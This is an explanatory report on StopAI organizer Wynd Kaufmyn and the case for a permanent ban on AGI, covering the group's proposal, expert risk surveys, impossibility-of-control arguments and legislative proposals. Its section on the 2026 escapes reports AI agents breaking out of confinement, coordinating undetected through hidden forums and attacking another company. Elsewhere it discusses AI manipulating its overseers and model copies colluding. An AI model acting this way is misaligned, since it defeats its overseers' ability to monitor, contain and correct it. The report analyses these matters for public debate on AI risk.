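# Wynd Kaufmyn's argument for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

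## Who Wynd Kaufmyn is and what StopAI wants banned

Wynd Kaufmyn is a retired teacher from Berkeley, California, and an organizer of StopAI (also written "Stop AI"), a San Francisco Bay Area protest group. StopAI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that is smarter than humans. The group believes that AGI could kill everyone and that nobody can show in advance that it won't. It also believes ordinary people should obstruct the companies trying to build AGI, breaking the law if necessary. In August 2026, Kaufmyn went to jail for helping to block the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting AI development.

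### From City College to StopAI

Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. Democracy Now! says she taught engineering, while KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in December 2025 that she taught computer science. Neither would make her an AI researcher, and StopAI members usually cite AI researchers, above all the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Kaufmyn was also a labor organizer at the college. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she met Rafael Mandelman there when he was on the college's board, and that she hopes to win him over to StopAI's cause. He is now president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

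Kaufmyn was an activist long before she took up AI. Morgan (2026), who interviewed her for the magazine UnHerd, writes that Berkeley's radical politics drew her there as a graduate student. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) mentions decades of activism, including protests against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America. Kaufmyn met StopAI's founders at a demonstration in support of Palestine outside an air force base. They told her about the group, and she started going to meetings. At a press conference in November 2025, she said she had learned at "these presentations" that "the fate of humanity" was at stake, and sooner than most people would think. KQED, which reported the remark, does not identify the presentations, though they were probably StopAI's own.

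Kaufmyn's reasons go beyond extinction. She told Morgan that the AI problem exists because corporations run the world, and that for her the campaign is "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist." The statement from jail also moves quickly from AI systems that may kill everyone to surveillance, the war in Gaza and lost jobs. Someone who doubts the extinction claim could still accept much of this. But Kaufmyn attributes these harms to AI already in use, so by themselves they are reasons to restrict existing systems, and only the extinction claim is a reason to ban AGI in particular.

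### The group

StopAI grew out of a disagreement over tactics. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI, a movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023 to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI". They wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently to change a law or policy, but PauseAI forbids its members to do so. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." The two men launched StopAI in 2024. A July 2025 protest notice from the group lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen (Stop AI, 2025).

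StopAI has stayed small. Matthew Hall, an activist who goes by Yakko, told KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) that he joined in June 2025 and moved into a house with the three core members, none of whom had a day job. A year later, about 20 members stood with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall before her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The group's methods include regular protests outside AI companies and sit-ins at their doors. Someone working for its legal defense also served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage at a public event. Since the trial, Kaufmyn has talked of turning from the companies toward City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies."

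Neither founder still leads StopAI, which says it removed both in 2025. Members elected Hall as leader that autumn, and by February 2026 Kaufmyn sat on a leadership council. Goldman counted five coleaders in April. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Gazetteer SF reported that he spoke at the group's press conference in June 2026, and it described him as still affiliated. He and Kaufmyn continue to appear together.

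StopAI has professed nonviolence from the start. In comments published with the press release *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organizer wrote that the group refuses to work with any activist who plans anything other than nonviolence. According to StopAI, Kirchner assaulted Hall in November 2025 over access to the group's money and renounced nonviolence. StopAI expelled him and informed the police. On the morning of November 21, members found his home unlocked and Kirchner gone. The group also warned the AI companies and published an account of the events on November 22, which is about as much as a small group could do. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, argues in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that the group's language had been dangerous all along. She cites a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that,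 if society took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers would have a bullet put through their head. The post is hard to reconcile with the group's stated principles, even though Reichstadter's own protests have been peaceful.

### What the Proposal would prohibit

The Stop AI Proposal, an undated document with no named author, gives the most detailed account of the demand. It mentions OpenAI's o3 model, announced on December 20, 2024, so this version cannot be much older than that. In the first lines, StopAI asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, but its detailed demands also cover considerably less capable systems.

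StopAI wants governments to make companies shut down all work on general-purpose AI and destroy existing general-purpose models, and to ban new ones permanently. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is not AGI by StopAI's definition, but the group draws the line there because GPT-4 can learn tasks it wasn't specifically programmed to do. StopAI argues that such a model could in principle learn to do AI research and then redesign itself repeatedly, a process known as recursive self-improvement, until no one could turn it off.

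StopAI first wants governments to limit the computing power used to train neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, which learn from data by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Governments would destroy any network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the figure for GPT-4. Techdirt noted that dozens of models had passed that limit by late 2025. Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, StopAI would then lower the cap to 10¹² operations, ten trillion times less. Governments would phase out systems above the lower cap gradually, to keep infrastructure from collapsing, but StopAI prefers a fast phase-out to a slow one because, it says, "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction."

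The lower figure is hard to take at face value because it would ban even networks that are tiny by present standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each example, so a network with one million weights needs about 6 × 10¹² operations to go through a million examples once, which is already over the cap. StopAI may have confused a total number of operations with a speed. The Proposal compares the cap to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and gives Watson's power as 80 teraFLOPs, a measure of operations per second. The comparison fails even if the cap is read as a speed, because 80 teraFLOPs is eighty times the cap.

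Companies that exist only to build general-purpose AI would have to disband, and governments would track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. StopAI also wants a new US federal agency whose members must have expert knowledge of AI, must not profit from it, and must believe that controlling an AGI is impossible. The last requirement helps make the ban permanent, because an official who came to think control was achievable would no longer qualify to serve, so the agency could hardly ever recommend lifting the ban.

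A separate list deals with harms that AI already causes. StopAI would outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and destroy any that already exist. It would forbid the use of AI in mass surveillance and censorship, and end the open release of large models. A majority of the members of any profession could also vote to keep an AI tool out of their work.

StopAI says in the Proposal that it would not necessarily ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." The computing cap would not apply to software that uses no neural network, which includes many older programs, such as route planners and traditional chess engines. StopAI also means to leave room for domain-specific tools, those that do one kind of job, though it is doubtful how much. A program that looks for tumors in scans is clearly domain-specific, but training a modern one takes far more than 10¹² operations.

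StopAI wants a ban on AGI, but journalists often shorten this to a ban on AI, an easy mistake given the group's name. Gazetteer SF, for one, wrote that StopAI wants a permanent, international ban on "the development of AI". The limits in the Proposal, however, would eliminate most of the AI that people now use if governments enforced them as written. It is unclear whether Kaufmyn wants all of that, since she did not mention computing caps or a ban on generated text in either the interview with Morgan or the statement from jail.

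### AGI, superintelligence and four kinds of policy

The scope of a ban on AGI depends on which definition a legislature adopts. The Proposal defines AGI as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. StopAI's July 2025 notice quotes two definitions that OpenAI has used: systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Morgan sets a lower bar, AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A law using that definition would take effect earlier than one using StopAI's.

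Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all tasks. Connor Leahy, who runs the US branch of the advocacy group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that it would outperform groups of people as well as individuals, in fields from science to military strategy. StopAI expects that once an AI can do AI research better than the best human researcher, it will build its own successors, and AGI will become superintelligence soon afterwards.

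StopAI has changed its term for what it wants banned from AGI to artificial superintelligence. Its October 2024 press release was about AGI, and so was its demand at the February 2025 blockade, as reported in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Stop AI (2025) still used the term AGI in its April and July protest notices. In September Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic, and TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* described the group as working to ban "AGI/ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By November Stop AI was advertising a press conference about the race to superintelligence, and its summary of the case did not mention AGI. That month Hall told KALW (2025) that the group wanted a "permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence".

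StopAI still uses the older term, and at the June 2026 press conference it called for a full stop to both AGI and superintelligence. Taken literally, a ban on superintelligence alone would be narrower, because a company could still build a system somewhat smarter than any single person. The difference matters little to StopAI, whose members fear that AGI could lead to superintelligence, but anyone drafting a statute would have to choose one term.

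StopAI wants a permanent ban on AGI, meaning a legal prohibition on developing it with no condition under which the ban would lapse. Campaigners and lawmakers could also choose other policies. A pause would temporarily halt development of the most capable AI systems. Regulation would let development continue under rules, such as compulsory safety tests. A conditional ban would end once stated conditions were met, such as proof of safety or public support.

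### The argument, reconstructed

Kaufmyn's own statements on all this are mostly spoken and brief: remarks at press conferences in 2025 and 2026, the conversation with Morgan, and a short statement recorded over the phone from jail. StopAI's collective texts give fuller reasoning, but they do not always represent every member's views, so a claim by StopAI or Kirchner is not necessarily Kaufmyn's. Hall told KALW that members agree on preventing extinction but not on everything else. The organizer who annotated the release *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* dismissed its warning that AGI might arrive within the year as making no sense.

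The four steps below are a reconstruction from those sources, in an order that Kaufmyn's remarks do not follow.

1. AGI could take control from humans and kill everyone. Kaufmyn says this herself, most plainly in the statement from jail.
2. Nobody can prove by experiment that an AI smarter than humans will stay safe forever. The wording is StopAI's, in the Proposal and the July 2025 notice, and Kirchner made the same point to KQED.
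3. Governments must therefore ban AGI permanently. In the July 2025 notice Stop AI supplies the link from the first two steps: extinction is irreversible, so the burden of proving absolute safety falls on the developers, and they can never meet it.
4. While companies keep building and governments let them, ordinary people must act to stop them, by civil disobedience if necessary. This is the step that Kaufmyn has put most fully in her own words. She and her co-defendants, she said in November 2025, "decided that we need to do everything we can to stop this."

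## The claim that AGI could cause extinction and cannot be made safe

At the press conference in November 2025, Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years," KQED reported. In a statement from jail that Democracy Now! broadcast nine months later, she gave no dates but said that companies are racing toward AI systems that "will eventually take control and, ultimately, may kill all of us." She treats loss of control as certain if the race continues, and extinction as a possible result. People could lose control of the world to AI and survive, and several of the expert estimates that StopAI cites count either loss of control or extinction.

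Kaufmyn claimed that there was a credible risk of extinction by 2028, which is weaker than saying that extinction was likely. She gave no probability, so "credible" could mean one chance in two or one in a hundred. Her window runs from November 2026 to November 2028. The early end has passed, which doesn't refute her claim, and the risk may have been real even if everyone is alive in 2029. The window does commit her to the view that an AI able to kill everyone has a real chance of existing before the end of 2028. If no such system is in sight by then, she will have been wrong about the date, though AGI could be just as dangerous in 2040.

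Stop AI accepts in its Proposal that it may be wrong about AGI arriving within a year or two. The group writes that if five years pass without AGI, "that is fine", whereas a mistake in the other direction would be fatal. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't make an early date more probable. Kaufmyn does have some expert support for an early date. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement could begin around 2027, but he did not know how long it would then take "to fully blow up."

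Kaufmyn's recorded remarks don't describe how AI would kill everyone, but her allies have said more. Leahy told Democracy Now! that engineers grow AI systems from data and don't understand the result, and that training by reward makes the systems ruthless in pursuing their goals. A superintelligence would also be software, so it could run as millions of copies. These points explain how humans might lose control. To argue that extinction could follow, Kirchner pointed to the many less intelligent species that humans have wiped out. The comparison gives people a reason to fear a more intelligent AI, since humans often destroyed those species as a side effect of wanting something else. But it is a poor guide to what an AI would want, because humans design, train and test AI systems, whereas those species had no such role in shaping humans.

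### What the experts' numbers measure

Gazetteer SF reported that before her trial in June 2026, Kaufmyn cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us." Altman has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But his worst-case remark doesn't include a probability, and a skeptic could reply that talk of enormous power helps a company attract investors.

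Hinton, the authority StopAI members cite most, has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50%. Both figures reflect how worried a very well-informed person is, not a calculation that someone else could check, and the gap between them suggests that the exact number deserves little weight. David Krueger, who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, puts the risk higher. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

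In its October 2024 press release, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, StopAI also cited polls in which, it said, AI experts put the chance that AGI would wipe out humanity at 14–30%. The lower figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean answer of 14.4% for a version of the question about the next 100 years. For a version with no deadline, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among 1,321 researchers. Both versions were about future AI advances in general and counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" together with extinction.

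A few very high answers can raise a mean far above the median. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%. The upper end of StopAI's range, 30%, is a median from a different poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which had 44 respondents. The StopAI organizer who annotated the press release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* warned that self-selection was a particular problem in that poll. When a reader objected that the AI Impacts median was only 5%, the organizer admitted having checked the 14% too quickly and agreed that a mean and a median should not be combined in one range.

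StopAI could have alarmed people with an accurate report of the larger poll, in which half the respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more. Critics doubt even that figure. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who had declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part, objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians, 5% in most cases and 10% in one. That addresses the wording of any single question, but not the possibility that worried researchers were more willing to answer. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part.

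Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a more recent University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, published in 2025. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about harms that are already happening. But it undercuts any suggestion that most AI researchers share Kaufmyn's priorities.

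The newest probabilities are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey that ran in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It asked forecasters to suppose either that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, or that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts answered:

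| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of people alive, so the chance of extinction can be no higher than these figures. The 2030 column covers all of Kaufmyn's window. Even assuming that something like AGI arrives by then, the median expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe that falls well short of extinction. If Kaufmyn means a much larger risk, she disagrees with most of the panel. She could also mean about 1%. A 1% chance that more than 800 million people die is serious, and most people would not accept it from any other industry.

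### From no proof of safety to no possible safety

In its October 2024 press release, StopAI put the probability that AGI would cause extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something fatal to humans. This is StopAI's most extreme figure, and it is the group's own estimate rather than a poll result. Kaufmyn does not repeat it in her statement from jail or in the remarks that KQED reported.

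Kirchner gave the underlying argument at the February 2025 blockade, telling KQED that there was "no way to prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever." Step by step, it goes like this:

1. AGI would be smarter than people.
2. It might eventually come to want something that leads to human extinction.
3. Nobody can prove that this will never happen.
4. Anyone who builds AGI therefore takes a risk of extinction that no amount of testing can bring to zero.

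The third step is correct. Developers can run only a finite number of tests, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the last one. The StopAI organizer added that nobody can experiment on an AGI before one exists, and that no mathematical model could capture all the effects of self-modifying machinery on the world around it. But this shows only that permanent safety can't be proved, which is also true of vaccines and dams. Engineers ask instead for good evidence that failure is rare enough. The organizer partly accepts this standard, writing that a guarantee of long-term risk "below some reasonably tiny % threshold" would also be enough. Developers cannot offer that guarantee for AGI today, but evidence could meet that standard.

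Kirchner's argument doesn't support the 99% figure. If nobody has proved a system safe, the chance of disaster could still be either 99% or 1%. The organizer called the inference "a reasoning leap." Ralston (2026) is more careful in *Stop!*, an appeal to AI developers. He grants that nobody knows for sure whether advanced models will take control, and argues that developers should stop because they don't know how to align the models reliably with human goals.

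To get near 99%, StopAI needs the much stronger claim that nobody can make AGI safe. Yampolskiy has defended this claim for years. On The Great Simplification, he compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion device, because the AI's builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much the AI improves itself and whoever attacks or hacks it. He argues that no complex software has that property and that something smarter than all of humanity certainly won't.

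Yampolskiy supports this with several more specific limits. Engineers can test a program that books flights because they know what an error looks like, such as a departure after the date the traveler needs to arrive. They don't know what errors to look for in a system that invents new physics. They also can't read its reasoning from the inside, because a neural network is a huge table of numbers, and learning what one of them responds to reveals little about the whole. He argues that confinement eventually fails too, because people have to look at the system's output to use it, and a clever enough system can manipulate them through that output. He thinks ordinary safety work has some value, but only because it gives people more time.

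Yampolskiy's extinction figure expresses this conclusion. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, the interviewer put it at 99.99% within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy joked about adding more nines. He explained on The Great Simplification that the percentage "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence," so averaging it with poll results would be a mistake.

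The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate laws tested for well over a century, and Yampolskiy has no comparable law of software. His standard is also stricter than survival requires. Complex programs do fail, but people usually notice and repair the fault, and humanity dies out only if a failure is both lethal and irreparable. Yampolskiy answers that people have always contained one another because they are roughly equal in power, and that this would no longer hold against something a million times smarter. That is a good reason to expect some failures to be irreparable. But he still assumes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually do something fatal, and he offers less support for this than for the difficulty of control.

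### Whether small risks must add up

The StopAI organizer tried to supply the missing step by arguing that all complex machines sometimes fail, so an AGI that persists will keep failing in uncontrolled ways. Over a long enough period, the organizer argued, the risk of extinction exceeds 99%. In the organizer's view, the AGI's goals hardly matter, because its hardware can be made and maintained under conditions that would kill people, and the components that spread will be those that make the environment more suitable for them.

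Whether small risks add up in this way depends on how they change over time. To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose an AGI has a 1% chance of causing extinction every year. The chance that humanity survives 100 years is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and after about 460 years the total risk exceeds 99%. If the risk instead starts at 1% but halves each year as people find and fix faults, the chance of surviving 100 years is about 98%, and it stays at about 98% forever because the later risks add up to almost nothing.

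A falling yearly risk isn't always enough to prevent eventual extinction. If the risk were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, extinction would still be certain eventually, because the sum of those risks grows without limit. But humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving the first century, and the total risk would take around 10²⁰⁰ years to reach 99%. So an argument that extinction will happen "eventually" can be technically correct but have no practical significance. StopAI would need to show that the yearly risk stays high or rises.

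The organizer posted the annotated release on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and several readers criticized it on this point. One observed that failures in semiconductor factories don't accumulate until all the workers are dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. The organizer replied that these factories have to stay tolerable for humans because they depend on human workers and suppliers, but an AGI that could maintain itself would not have to. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that one source of correction would disappear. Another reader pointed out that an AGI might have its own reasons to find and fix faults. The organizer answered that there are fundamental limits to how well any system can track its own effects.

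That reader also suggested dividing power among several AI agents, so that if one went wrong, the others could contain it. Again using the writer's own numbers, if five agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a catastrophe requires three to fail at once, the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. That figure holds only if the failures are independent, and copies of one model are likely to fail together. Yampolskiy also says that copies readily cooperate because each can treat the others as itself.

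Other readers objected to the style of reasoning. One quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought most scientists would probably regard an earlier essay in the same vein as crankery. The organizer replied that they had never claimed to have a mathematical proof, and that a researcher was still working to put the argument into mathematical notation. The same reader thought that most of the impossibility results Yampolskiy lists rest on assumptions too strong to settle anything about AI, and compared them to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for predicting how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove something about a particular program that they designed with the proof in mind. A more sympathetic critic wished that StopAI would drop the 99% figure, because even natural allies in PauseAI would have to disown it.

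### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he told Goldman (2026) that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" and that he was now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

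Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, challenges the second step of Kirchner's argument. He wants to train a system to make honest predictions about the world and to give it no goals of its own. It would then have nothing to gain by deceiving or manipulating anyone, and it would not develop a fatal goal. Bengio thinks it could speed up scientific research and supervise more dangerous AI agents.

But Bengio is describing a research program, and nobody has yet shown that it works at a superhuman level. Yampolskiy would presumably ask how anyone could check the predictions of a system so much smarter than its users. Bengio worries that the wrong people could misuse even a safe method, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep building agents instead. Goldman adds that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share Bengio's confidence. Bengio's change of mind therefore counts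 against the claim that safe AGI is impossible. It is much weaker evidence for the safety of the AGI that companies are now trying to build, and Bengio hopes only that a solution will arrive in time.

### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a secure environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Leahy told Democracy Now! that a swarm of agents had worked together inside OpenAI's network for months without any human noticing. Yampolskiy put the number of agents in the thousands and the duration at four months, and mentioned hidden forums. Leahy also said the damage "was very small." By November, according to Ralston, several leading developers had reported models that got around their isolation and successfully attacked outside systems.

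Some developers seem to have taken the danger seriously. Yampolskiy said that leaders of the top labs had suggested they might be open to pausing, and he thought at least two labs had paused their most advanced work for a couple of weeks. He also mentioned a letter in which perhaps 1,200 workers at leading labs begged the government to make it possible for them to slow down. In August, according to Democracy Now!, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty about how its models behave. Leahy dismissed all such ratings as marketing. In September, AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's co-founders thought kill switches might have to become compulsory.

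Yampolskiy thinks the escape confirms the prediction he published in 2012 that AI would break out of any confinement. The evidence supports him on that narrow point, since agents well short of superintelligence got out. The escape also weakens the reply that people would notice and correct a fault in time, because a kill switch is of little use during months when nobody knows anything is wrong.

None of this shows how likely extinction is. The agents did little harm, and no source reports that they tried to kill anyone or could have. People eventually found out, and OpenAI changed its procedures, which is how a yearly risk comes down. But the systems are becoming more capable each year, so the next undetected failure could do more damage than the last. Some experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth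 of humanity. The escapes of 2026 were presumably such warnings. Their effect on the danger depends on whether developers and governments can now reduce the risk faster than new capabilities increase it.

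## Why a permanent ban, and what jobs and public consent add

StopAI argues that governments must ban AGI forever because nobody can prove it safe. That premise doesn't fully support a permanent ban, since someone who doubts that AGI is safe has a reason to ban it now but might think differently after fifty years of research. Kaufmyn and StopAI also object that AGI would take people's jobs and that the public never agreed to the risk. Both objections support a ban, though not always a permanent one.

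| Premise | Policy it supports | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that AGI is safe | Conditional ban | Good evidence of safety |
| Nobody can ever make AGI safe | Permanent ban | Nothing |
| AGI would take everyone's job | Ban even on safe AGI | A way for people to live well and keep power without jobs |
| The public has not agreed to the risk | Conditional ban | Public consent |

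The evidence that nobody has shown AGI to be safe is good, but the evidence that nobody ever could is much weaker. On safety grounds, then, Stop AI has a better case for a ban that lasts until AGI is proven safe than for the permanent ban it wants. If Yampolskiy is right that safe AGI is impossible, the conditional ban would never end anyway. If he is wrong, a permanent ban would deprive people of whatever a safe AGI could have done for them. Stop AI mentions two hoped-for benefits, a cure for cancer and a fix for climate change. It answers that building AGI for their sake makes no sense without proof that it will stay safe forever, but this is a reason to wait for proof, not to ban AGI permanently.

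StopAI could defend permanence on political grounds instead. Officials might wrongly decide that a company had met the condition, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press them every year to say it had. A ban with no exit condition would give lobbyists fewer decisions to influence. This is probably the best argument for permanence, but any later Congress can repeal an American statute. In practice a permanent ban would last until legislators changed their minds, and a conditional one would at least specify what evidence they should look for.

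### Bans, pauses and the Sanders–Casar bill

Most of StopAI's allies ask for less than a permanent ban. PauseAI (2024) wants a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it. The institute says more than 71,000 people have signed. Leahy, of ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should make creating superintelligence a crime. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

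| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| StopAI | General-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, and later most neural networks | Never |
| PauseAI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
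| ControlAI (Leahy) | Creation of superintelligence | No end condition given |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with certain warning traits | Never |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | When a new federal department has its staff and has set rules |

PauseAI and StopAI would halt AI development at almost the same level of ability, but PauseAI expects development to resume one day, while StopAI wants governments to destroy the models that already exist. The Statement's first condition is also easier to meet than StopAI's standard, because scientists can reach a consensus without a proof, as they have on the safety of vaccines. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* does not require certainty. If most AI researchers one day judged superintelligence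 controllable and the public agreed, the Statement's signatories would have no further objection under its terms, but StopAI would still object.

The Sanders–Casar bill uses the word superintelligence, but it comes close to banning what StopAI calls AGI. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The text they introduced seems to have dropped "match." According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that is better than people at most things but very bad at a few could therefore count as superintelligence under the bill without being AGI in StopAI's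 sense, which allows no such gaps.

The ban also extends to what the bill calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A system with any one such trait would be banned, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine. The first trait on the bill's list is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems, which seems right if the sponsors described the models accurately. Casar has said, correctly, that the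 bill would not pause all AI, but it could cover much more than its title suggests.

Sanders and Casar's bill would punish violations more harshly than StopAI's Proposal, which would disband companies but specifies no crime or prison term. Under the bill, individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the two lawmakers call the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. They compare these penalties with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Leahy makes the same comparison but did not suggest a sentence. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which matters because developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

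After the pause, the bill would require companies to get a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. Other members of Congress want mild regulation without a pause. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, two House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as directing a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. Such guidelines would be too weak on either StopAI's or PauseAI's premises, because if AGI might kill everyone, companies should not be free to ignore them.

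The ban is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, but not all of them have endorsed making the ban permanent. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future."

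### Jobs

In the statement from jail, Kaufmyn said that AI is "going to take all of our jobs" and has "already taken many of them." The prediction follows almost directly from StopAI's definition of AGI, which includes being more economically productive than any one human in every domain. An employer who could rent such a system for less than a worker's wage would have little reason to hire anyone, except where customers insisted on a person. The claim that AI has already taken many jobs is harder to check, because employers also cut jobs when sales fall or borrowing gets expensive, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

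Taxing the owners of AI to pay everyone an income, the usual reply to job losses, would replace wages but not the other things people get from work. Stop AI argues that people who enjoyed their work would lose their purpose in life. People could also lose political power, a broader argument that Kaufmyn's statement does not spell out. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and governments have had to listen to ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all of that work, votes would be the only leverage people had left, and those in power would have less to lose by ignoring the public. The government might then cut the income payments, and people with no labor to withhold would struggle to stop it.

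Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. But they live among working people who pay the taxes and expect pensions of their own, so their position may not survive the end of work. Norway offers some hope because it has stayed democratic while collecting huge oil revenues, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If that order matters, a country would want secure rights to income and political control over AI before it let AGI take over the work. This supports a ban until institutions can guarantee both, and a permanent ban only if no institution ever could.

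The Proposal states StopAI's belief that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence," which would rule out AGI even if it were safe and everyone had an income and a vote. This is a view about what matters, so no experiment could refute it, and it offers a permanent reason for a ban that a prediction about unemployment does not. But it will persuade only those who share it. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably care more about finding a cure than about whether a human found it.

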